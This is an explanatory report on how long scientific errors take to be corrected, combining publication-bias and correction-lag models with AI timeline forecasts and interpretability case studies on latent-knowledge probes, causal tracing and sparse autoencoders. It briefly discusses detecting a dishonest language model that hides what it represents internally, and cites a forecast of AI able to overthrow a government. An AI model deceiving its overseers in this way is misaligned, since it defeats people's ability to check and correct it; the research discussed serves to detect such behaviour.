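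Errors can survive this way even when they can be detected from the published article, without a new experiment. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* identified 243 articles with problematic images in laboratory research on subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. Nobody had flagged 231 of them before, although some had been in print for more than ten years. Scientific American reports that a fifth or more of psychology studies may contain basic statistics that are inconsistent with one another.

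### Negative results that nobody publishes

Even when researchers do test a false claim, their results can't change anyone's mind if they stay in a drawer. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2018), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, built a mathematical model of how much this matters. It follows one claim, which is either true or false, through a series of tests:

1. Researchers test the claim. If it is false, a test wrongly supports it with probability *α*. If it is true, a test wrongly contradicts it with probability *β*.
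2. They publish every positive result, but only a fraction *ρ* of the negative ones.
3. Readers see only the published results and update their belief by Bayes' rule, as though nothing were missing. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − *β*)/*α*. Each negative result multiplies them by *β*/(1 − *α*).
4. Testing stops when belief rises above an upper threshold, and the claim becomes accepted fact, or falls below a lower one, and the community rejects it.

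An example shows how a false claim can come to be accepted. Let *α* be 0.05 and *β* be 0.4, values that Nissen and colleagues use, and suppose readers start with even odds that the claim is true. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.05, or 12. A negative result multiplies them by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. Negative results shift the odds less because these tests often miss a real effect. Since the claim is false, 20 tests will on average give 1 positive result and 19 negative ones.

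If researchers publish 2 of the 19 negative results, the odds change by a factor of

12 × (0.4/0.95)² ≈ 2.1,

so readers become *more* confident in a claim that 19 tests out of 20 have contradicted. If researchers publish 4 of the 19, the factor is

12 × (0.4/0.95)⁴ ≈ 0.38,

and confidence falls. After ten rounds at the lower publication rate, the odds stand at about 1,900 to 1, which is beyond even a strict threshold of 99.9% certainty. By then researchers have run 200 tests, 190 of them have come out negative, and the community has accepted the claim as fact.

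Real results arrive in a random order, so the model gives a probability of acceptance. With these error rates and a strict threshold, Nissen and colleagues find that a false claim will probably become accepted fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. True claims are almost always accepted no matter how often negative results are published, so an outsider can't tell from a field's successes whether it has this problem.

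The readers in the model go wrong because they don't know how many results go unpublished. After seeing the same three papers, one positive and two negative, a reader who knew that only 2 in 19 negative results are published would divide the claim's odds by about 37 instead of doubling them. But researchers can rarely estimate how many results their colleagues haven't published.

Drug trials are one of the few places where unpublished negative results can be counted, because companies register the trials with the US Food and Drug Administration before anyone knows the results. In a set of antidepressant trials that Nissen and colleagues cite, 37 of the 38 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 24 negative trials, 3 were published as negative, 5 were published in a way that made them look positive, and the other 16 were not published. Three in 24 is 12.5%, well below 20%, though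 the 20% figure depends on the error rates in the example and would be different for other tests.

In the model, demanding more evidence before accepting a claim often fails to prevent false claims from being accepted. Each publication raises or lowers belief in a claim, and as publications accumulate, the outcome depends less on chance and more on their average effect. If researchers publish so few negative results that the average publication supports a false claim, a stricter standard gives belief more time to drift the wrong way. When a quarter of tests on a false claim come out positive and researchers publish fewer than about 30% of negative results, raising the standard makes acceptance of the false claim more likely. If questionable research practices have pushed the false positive rate to 25% while researchers report it as 5%, some false claims become accepted as fact even when every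 negative result is published.

In the model, it does help if negative results become easier to publish as belief in the claim grows. This may already happen, since editors like surprising results. When evolutionary biologists proposed that more symmetrical animals mate more successfully, the early papers all reported strong associations. As the idea became established, a growing share of papers found none.

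The model counts published tests, so it can't predict how many years an error will last. It also leaves out an important way that errors get corrected. Accepted claims have implications for other claims, so a false one produces contradictions, which build up until somebody traces them to their source, as a graduate student did with the viscosity of air. But this may take a long time. Once a false claim is accepted, researchers take it for granted and journals seldom want another test of it, so it escapes much of the ordinary checking that might have exposed it.

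### Errors that lean the same way

More studies bring a field closer to the truth if their errors are independent. If a hundred people weigh a parcel on a hundred cheap scales, some readings will be too high and others too low, and the average will be close to the true weight. If they all use one scale that reads two kilograms heavy, the average will be two kilograms too high, and the close agreement between the readings will make that average look reliable. In general, if each study is wrong by a shared amount *b* plus a random amount of typical size *σ*, the average of *n* studies is wrong by *b* plus a random amount of typical size *σ*/√*n*. Extra studies shrink the random part but don't change *b*.

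In *"Non-Markovian" and "Directional" Errors Inhibit Scientific Self-Correction*, Agley, Deemer and Allison (2025) argue that people who call science self-correcting usually have random errors in mind, such as two digits swapped in a table. They describe two other kinds. A directional error comes from an assumption shared by a whole field, for example that the subject of study is basically good. A non-Markovian error makes later errors more likely. The name comes from physics, where a process is non-Markovian if its past affects its future in ways that its present state does not capture. If one team publishes a paper using a faulty method, other teams may copy the method because the first team got away with it.

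Their example is the belief that gardening prevents or treats obesity. In Sensible Medicine's *Errors in Science*, a summary of the argument for general readers, they say that no study shows such an effect and that expecting a large one was never reasonable. Yet a 2023 review of the evidence listed improved body mass index (BMI) among the benefits of school gardening. Some of the studies it cited for this had not measured BMI, and others had found no change. A 2025 review cited the 2023 review as showing improvements. It also cited one of the 2023 review's sources, a study that found changes in gardening and cooking behaviour were not associated with changes in BMI or waist size.

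Here the number of supportive publications grew without any new supporting evidence. Counting papers would have made a reader more confident between 2023 and 2025, even though checking the cited studies would have revealed the error in an afternoon. Agley and colleagues expect the literature to be corrected eventually. One case can't show how common the pattern is, and they chose this one because it illustrates their categories well. *Non-Random and Intentional Errors*, a reply by Byrnes, suggests that they overlooked errors that researchers make deliberately without committing fraud. If such errors are common, better training would help less than Agley and colleagues hope, because the researchers making them already know they are errors.

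### Failed replications that readers miss

Sound published evidence against a claim ends the detection lag, but specialists may ignore it. In 2015 a large project tried to repeat findings from top psychology journals, and about 60% did not replicate. Von Hippel reports that by 2022 researchers were still citing the findings that had failed to replicate as often as those that had replicated, and rarely mentioned the failure.

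Citations of four well-known psychology papers showed a similar pattern after large replications contradicted them. *The slow path to self-correction in science* (2021), an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, describes how John Ioannidis and colleagues tracked these citations. One of the four was a 1998 paper on "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. In 2016 a study with 2,141 participants found no such effect, but citations of the original did not fall. Across the four papers, favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most citing articles ignored the replications. Of those that acknowledged them, only half offered any argument or evidence in defence of the original finding.

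Citations of retracted papers fall much further, by 60% in the PubMed data. One likely reason is that journals attach the retraction notice to the paper, whereas a failed replication is a separate paper that readers have to find. Ioannidis suggests that some researchers who cited the four papers did not know about the replications. Others may have known and preferred the original. Olavo Amaral, who leads a Brazilian project to repeat biomedical experiments, told the magazine that researchers often cite papers to support a point they already want to make.

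A failed replication can also be mistaken, so defenders of the original result can dispute it. In 1988 Fritz Strack reported that people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen in the mouth in a way that forced a smile. Researchers who repeated the experiment in 2016 found no effect. Strack answered that the new participants knew a camera was filming them, which might have changed how they behaved. His objection is reasonable, and another experiment could test it. But each objection of this kind can add years to the acceptance lag, and psychology has no equivalent of BASF inviting Ostwald to make the process work himself.

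### The influence of senior scientists

Bosch prevailed over Ostwald because his employer needed ammonia more than Ostwald's goodwill. But a junior academic who contradicts a leading figure may depend on that person's friends for a job, a grant or a favourable review. Consistent with this, the falsified papers in leading journals took much longer to retract when the suspect was senior.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for a wider effect in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. The economists identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They compared the small subfields in which each had worked, before and after the death, with similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived. After a death, the scientist's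 former collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. These additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these researchers were new to the subfield and drew on different earlier research.

The comparison group makes it unlikely that general growth in science explains the difference. But the study did not examine whether the stars had been wrong about anything, so it does not measure how long corrections take to be accepted. Newcomers can add articles and citations to a subfield by asking new questions rather than correcting errors, and a subfield can change direction because its old questions have been answered. The study does suggest that capable outsiders stay away while a dominant scientist is alive, even though some of their work would be valuable. If that work includes corrections,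 some errors will last as long as a career. If fields could change only through deaths, they should change far more when one occurs, so the modest average effect counts against Planck's remark as a general rule.

### What more work or money could change

Some of these obstacles would yield to a larger budget, and others would hardly move.

| Cause of delay | Lag it mainly lengthens | Would more work or money remove it? |
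|---|---|---|
| Nobody has run a feasible test | Detection | Yes |
| Only one laboratory has the equipment | Detection | Yes, at a price |
| Readers don't know about failed replications | Acceptance and spread | Mostly |
| Researchers leave negative results unpublished | Detection and acceptance | Partly |
| A whole field shares an assumption | Detection | Only if it pays for people who don't share it |
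| Juniors and outsiders defer to a leading scientist | Acceptance | Hardly |
| The failure takes years to appear | Detection | Hardly |

Negative results go unpublished partly because of cost. Posting a manuscript on a preprint server is free, but writing it takes weeks, which a funder could pay for. The harder problem is that hardly anyone gets a job or a promotion for experiments that found nothing. Nissen and colleagues note that researchers themselves hold back many of these results, so a journal that welcomes them may still receive few.

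Ignorance of failed replications should take less effort to fix. In 2012 the psychologists Joshua Hartshorne and Adena Schachner proposed databases that would link each study to later attempts to repeat it. Software could use such a database to post warnings like RetractionBot's on Wikipedia, but people would still have to correct the text.

Waiting for an outcome to occur is the hardest delay to shorten with money. A larger trial can reach an answer sooner if the outcome is something like a heart attack, because more patients will have one in a given year. But if a harm takes ten years to develop in each patient, adding patients doesn't shorten the wait. Researchers can look for early signs of the harm instead, but they then need evidence that those signs predict it, and the first good evidence of that also takes ten years.

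## How much correction fits into the time that AI forecasts leave?

How many errors a field can correct before a decision deadline depends on when the deadline falls, and forecasters disagree about that by decades. They disagree partly because they expect AI to improve at different rates and partly because they are predicting different milestones. Some predict when AI will automate AI research, doing the work of a leading company's researchers. Others predict when AI will reach human level, matching people at nearly all work, or when it will become superintelligent. A company could automate its own research well before AI could do every office job.

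### Forecasts in December 2026

The nearest dates are for automated AI research. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers this milestone reached only when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably meet this standard in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simpler projections, which extend trends such as AI's share of research tasks at Anthropic, give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

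The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently moved to a similar view. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason was AI's sudden success with well-specified problems in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research consists largely of such problems, because a company can try a training recipe and measure whether it works without knowing why. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agreed with critics that current models lack basic learning abilities and cannot automate all office work.

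Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave this forecast in a debate on 27 November, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50% and, by Patel's account, expects superintelligence in 2027. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed stock of computer chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it could.

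The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Surveys and forecasting platforms have given later dates, but their figures are older. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the central estimates on prediction markets for artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, were in the 2030s. The most recent large survey of AI researchers, answered in 2023, gave a median of 2047 for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers answered before the progress that changed Patel's mind. They also put the full automation of labour at 2116, almost seventy years after their date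 for AI that can do every task, which suggests their answers depended heavily on the wording.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in the debate with Erdil | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| Christiano, as reported by Mowshowitz | Superintelligence | 1 in 3 chance within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | Automated AI research | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI (an aim) | Automated AI research | March 2028 |
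| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, in the debate with Kokotajlo | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | AI better and cheaper than people at every task | Median 2047 |

### How far the forecasts have moved

Much of the movement in November followed one study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck to progress.

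The estimate comes from an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

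Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecast dates. They take it to mean that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. But if progress is really 1.4 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, AI alone makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. That would still be a substantial speed-up, but a much weaker reason to bring a forecast forward by a year.

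The group's dates have moved in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding alone was late 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved that median to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because coding agents were improving faster than they had expected. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research before 2029. By November the whole group thought fully automated AI research was likely in 2027.

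Recent forecasting records give some reason to take the early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If OpenAI's goal also takes up to three times as long as planned, the automated researcher will arrive between March 2028 and early 2031. This adjustment is rough because a pattern in six-month predictions may not hold for longer ones.

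The doubts about an intelligence explosion also predate the latest evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. That would be a threefold acceleration, and METR's central estimate for one company is already twofold. But the report's reasons for doubt still apply. Researchers have to manage vague goals, and it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

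### Several deadlines

Developers will make many of the important decisions before each of these milestones, so no single date is the deadline for correcting errors about alignment. The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected automation to come in stages, with AI tools first making human researchers faster, then AI handling parts of a project while people set its direction, and eventually AI carrying out whole research cycles alone. Before each step, a company has to decide how much to trust its systems. It might let AI write safety tests in 2027, choose which experiments to run in 2028 and design the training of its own successor in 2029. A mistaken belief about how to detect deception in a model could affect all three decisions, and a correction in 2028 would come too late for the tests already written.

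Some of these points may pass without anyone being sure at the time. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published this on 5 November, nearly four months later.

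The final milestone can therefore be a misleading choice for *T*, the decision deadline. Even if Erdil is right that full automation arrives in 2040, companies could hand safety research to AI in 2030, and they would have to find any error in their reasons for doing so before the handover. A company would have more time to find such an error if its human researchers kept the skills and tools to take the work back.

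### A simple model of correction

The model below illustrates how lags and deadlines interact. Nobody has measured the lag for decision-relevant errors in alignment, so the model uses round numbers that cover a wide range.

Suppose a field holds some errors today, and each has the same chance of being corrected in any year, however long it has already lasted. If the median lag is *m* years, half the errors remain after *m* years, a quarter after 2*m* and an eighth after 3*m*. After *T* years the share still standing is 2^(−*T*/*m*), so

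share corrected = 1 − 2^(−*T*/*m*).

| Median lag | Corrected in 1 year | Corrected in 5 years | Corrected in 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 97% | over 99% |
| 4 years | 16% | 58% | 91% |
| 12 years | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| 30 years | 2% | 11% | 28% |

One year takes us to the end of 2027, five years to just past Patel's date, and 14 years to Erdil's median. For comparison, four years is close to the median time to correct citations of retracted papers on Wikipedia, 12 years is close to the delay before most experts recommended clot-dissolving drugs, and 30 years is close to the time biologists took to correct the human chromosome count. These delays cover different parts of the error-correction lag, so they show only that the values in the table are realistic for some kinds of error.

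In this model, a field can correct 90% of its errors within *T* years only if its median lag is at most about 0.3*T*. That limit is less than four months for a one-year deadline, 1.5 years for a five-year deadline, and 4.2 years for a 14-year deadline.

A field can correct a high share of its errors by a deadline and still have a good chance of missing at least one. Suppose a decision rests on five mistaken beliefs and the deadline is five years away. With a median lag of one year, each belief has a 97% chance of being corrected in time, so the chance that all five are corrected is 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 85%. With a median lag of four years, that chance is 7%, even though the field corrects more than half its errors by the deadline.

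Uncertainty about the deadline lowers the expected share of errors corrected below what the average date suggests. Take a median lag of four years, and suppose the deadline is equally likely to be one year away or 14. The average is 7.5 years, which would allow 73% of the errors to be corrected. But the field corrects 16% if the deadline is early and 91% if it is late, for an expected share of 54%. The extra years in the late case help less than the missing years hurt in the early one, because most of the errors have already been corrected by 7.5 years. When forecasts disagree this widely, we should calculate the share corrected by each plausible date and then average the shares.

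### Errors that enter along the way

So far the model covers only errors that exist today. Alignment researchers will also make new ones, particularly as they study new kinds of AI system. Let *a* be the number of new errors a year. An error made *s* years before the deadline has a chance of 2^(−*s*/*m*) of still standing when the deadline arrives. Adding up these chances over the whole period gives the expected number of new errors still uncorrected after *T* years:

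(*a* × *m* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*m*)), where ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

If four new errors enter each year and the median correction lag is one year, about 5.6 of the 20 errors that enter over five years remain uncorrected at the end. Roughly half of those date from the final year. With the same lag, 97% of the older errors were corrected.

The expected number of uncorrected errors levels off at about 5.8, because the field soon makes errors as fast as it corrects them. Only a shorter lag or a lower rate of new errors would reduce it. With a median lag of four years, 13.4 of the 20 errors would remain.

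A developer can also choose which claims to rely on. If a decision in the one-year example rests only on claims that are at least a year old, the expected number of errors among them falls from 5.6 to 2.7. But the newest claims may be the only ones about the newest system. If a company relies entirely on experiments with the previous year's models to decide whether to trust a model trained in March, it is assuming that the new model behaves like the older ones, and that assumption could be wrong.

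### When only part of the lag can shrink

AI might shorten correction lags as well as deadlines. But a large speed-up in one part of the process can have a modest effect on the total. Suppose an error would normally last 20 years. Ten of those years go on work that AI could do ten times as fast, such as rereading papers and repeating calculations. The other ten go on waiting for outcomes and persuading people. The new lag is

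10/10 + 10 = 11 years.

If AI did its half instantly, the lag would still be ten years. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning to computers that can speed up only part of a program. In general, if a fraction *p* of a lag *L* becomes *s* times as fast, the new lag is *L* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

The field corrects 16% of its errors within five years if the median lag is 20 years, and 27% if it is 11 years. A tenfold speed-up would have to apply to five-sixths of the work to reduce the median from 20 years to five. If it applied to all of the work, the median would fall to two years, but correcting 90% of errors within five years requires a median of 1.5 years.

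The split between the two halves is invented, and it would differ from one error to another. Correcting a wrong sign in a proof involves almost no waiting, so AI could remove nearly all of the lag. For an error in a claim about how a model behaves after a year of use, most of the lag is the year spent waiting to observe that behavior.

### Testing the assumptions

Assuming a constant chance of correction probably underestimates how long the most persistent errors last. With a constant chance, the mean lag would be about 1.44 times the median. Among the retracted PubMed papers, the mean was almost twice the median, so there were more very slow corrections than a constant chance would produce. A mixture of easy and hard errors would explain this, because the easy ones are corrected early, so those that remain are increasingly hard to correct.

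When some errors take much longer to correct than others, a field's early success is a poor basis for prediction. Suppose half of a field's errors have a median lag of one year and the other half 30 years. In the first year the field corrects 26% of them. Anyone who expected it to keep correcting 26% of the remaining errors each year would predict that 78% would be corrected after five years. The actual figure would be 54%, and nearly all the remaining errors would be from the slow half.

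The chance of correction can also rise over time. Some claims can't be shown to be false until a certain kind of system exists, so the chance is zero for years, and then a single experiment settles the question. For these claims, it matters whether the system exists before the decision is made or whether deploying it is itself the decision.

Errors are also not independent, because they often share a source, as when several physical constants depended on one wrong value for the viscosity of air. Dependence doesn't change the expected share of errors corrected, but it makes extreme results, such as all or none being corrected, more likely. In the earlier example of five mistaken beliefs, with a median lag of four years and a deadline in five, there is a 7% chance that all are corrected and a 1% chance that none is, if the errors are independent. If all five come from the same faulty method,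 so that they are corrected together or not at all, the chances are 58% and 42%. A field in that position would benefit from putting a lot of effort into checking the shared method, since one correction would remove every error.

Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, because correction depends on how much checking people do, and that can grow. Suppose checking effort doubles every two years and the chance of correction rises in proportion. Five calendar years then contain as much checking as 13.4 years at today's rate. With a median lag of 12 years at today's rate, the field would correct 54% of its errors by the deadline instead of 25%. This is close to a best case, because extra researchers can't shorten the wait for a slow outcome and may repeat one another's work.

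Faster AI research also brings the deadline forward if the decision comes when AI reaches a certain level of ability. If progress doubles in speed, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, a deadline that was five years away at the old pace is now 2.5 years away. If the median correction lag was originally four years, the share of errors corrected before the deadline depends on how much of the correction process also doubles in speed.

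| Part of the lag that doubles in speed | New median lag | Corrected before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2 years | 58% |
| Half | 3 years | 44% |
| None | 4 years | 35% |

If correction fully keeps pace with the acceleration, a shorter AI timeline is no reason for extra concern about errors. METR's estimate isn't enough to tell whether correction is keeping pace, because it covers progress on well-specified tasks, and the harder questions in alignment are seldom well specified. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

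### Why only decision-relevant errors count

The model treats all errors alike, but most have no bearing on whether a company should train or release a system. A field could correct 95 of its 100 errors in time and still make a disastrous choice if its decision depended on the other five, while correcting only those five could be enough to choose well. The overall correction rate is therefore useful only if errors that affect the decision are corrected about as quickly as the rest. They might be corrected faster because more people have a reason to check them, or slower because weak feedback makes them harder to detect.

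Counting only decision-relevant errors can make the earlier figures much less alarming. If only one in ten of the 5.6 uncorrected errors is decision-relevant, the expected number is about 0.56. If errors arise independently, the chance that at least one such error remains at the deadline is about 43%. The one-in-ten share is as arbitrary as the figure of four new errors a year. A serious estimate would start with the decision. A company could list the beliefs that would have to be true for a release to be safe, and ask how old each one is, how it could be wrong and who has tried to disprove it.

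The direction of the error also matters. If researchers wrongly believe that a safe model is dangerous, a company may lose money by delaying it and the public may wait longer for its benefits, but researchers still have time to find the mistake. If they wrongly believe that a dangerous model is safe, releasing it may end the chance to correct the mistake. A wrong belief does less damage when the decision has other support. If a company will release a model only when it passes two tests, and the tests can't fail for the same reason, an error about one test leads to a bad release only if the other also misses the problem.

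## How quickly has alignment research corrected its own mistakes?

Most claims in alignment research are too recent to have lasted decades, and nobody has collected the ones that failed. However, a few well-known technical claims can be dated, along with the tests that went against them. The four cases here come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In three, sound evidence against the claim appeared within a year and a half. The fourth is still disputed, and if the critic is right, the error lasted more than six years.

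### Reading off what a model knows

A language model may output a falsehood even when something inside it represents the truth, for instance because it is imitating people who believe a myth. Developers who could read that internal representation could catch a dishonest model without knowing the right answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do this, called contrast-consistent search or CCS. It has four steps:

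1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the final word no longer separates them.
4. Train a probe, which is a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true.

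The training uses no correct answers. If *p*⁺ is the probability that the probe gives the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ the probability it gives the "No" version, training tries to minimise

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe is confident about one of the answers. Truth has this pattern, and Burns and colleagues thought that few other features inside a model would have it. On average across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Misleading prompts cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the accuracy of CCS.

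Doubts appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, in the same month as the paper. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues list the early criticisms in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). In December 2022 Robert Huben suggested that a model able to play many characters might contain many truth-like features. By March 2023 Fabien Roger had built several different probes that were all accurate and met the CCS criterion, so the criterion did not identify one thing the model knew. In May Scott Emmons pointed out that in the original paper's results, a standard statistical method that ignores consistency did 97–98% as well as CCS.

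Farquhar and colleagues then proved in December 2023 that any yes-no property satisfies the criterion. Let *h* be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the others. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes the first term [*h* − *h*]², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always zero. The probe gets a perfect score even though its output depends only on whether the number of letters is even.

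The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might never find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The accuracy of probes that had told good reviews from bad ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the final word. In a less artificial test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes might only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, which would not be knowledge either.

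The detection lag was therefore about three months if Roger's probes count as the first sound evidence, and twelve if only the proof does. The acceptance lag is harder to date because nobody polled the specialists. Burns discussed the critique with its authors before they published it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) cites Emmons's forum post. By July 2024, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) treated the problem as established and tried to repair the method.

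### Where a model keeps a fact

In February 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which part of a model carries a fact. A model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. If researchers add random noise to the model's internal representation of "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activations in one small part of the model at a time. If this raises the probability of "Seattle" again, that part must carry information about the fact.

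On average, the effects were strongest in the early and middle layers of the model. Meng's group built an editing method called ROME, which overwrites a fact by changing one of those layers. ROME worked very well, which seemed to confirm the tracing.

Eleven months later, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, got right. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit to a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

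The earlier comparison had used averages, which hid the mismatch. ROME also scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so its success at one layer was poor evidence that the facts were stored there. In Mayo's terms the test was not severe, because an edit would probably have succeeded even if tracing had identified the wrong layer. Hase and colleagues name a dozen studies in which researchers had checked their conclusions similarly, by altering the component they thought responsible and observing the change in the model's behaviour.

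Hase and colleagues reject only part of the original claim. They still think causal tracing shows where a model carries information, but not that it shows where someone should intervene. They tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Their experiments covered two fairly small models and short factual sentences, so the relationship might differ in larger models or for other kinds of knowledge.

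### Sparse autoencoders

The next method, the sparse autoencoder, attracted far more effort. A single neuron in a model often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to study one by one. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to rebuild each set of the model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns. They hope each entry will match one recognisable concept.

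Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* made sparse autoencoders popular in October 2023. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 conference paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, called them an effective technique for discovering interpretable features. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team said in a progress update that scaling up sparse autoencoders was one of its two main goals.

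Two of those eight authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the first major test that went against the method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether the dictionaries help to build probes by comparing them with simple alternatives. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team recalls being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once it found a good simple method to compare against.

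A second negative result followed in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which compute one weighted sum of the activations and need very little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

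The first of these results came in February 2025, 16 months after October 2023, though that start date is debatable because the original claim was vague. The tests mainly corrected an expectation about usefulness, since a dictionary can contain recognisable concepts and still be worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful prompts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested the more basic claim in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data whose true features they knew in advance. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

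The preprint of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* calls the scarcity of earlier negative results surprising. In Nissen and colleagues' model, a false claim can persist when few negative results are published. Forums may have helped, since Smith and colleagues say their findings were not a good fit for a paper, and without an informal outlet those findings might have gone unpublished.

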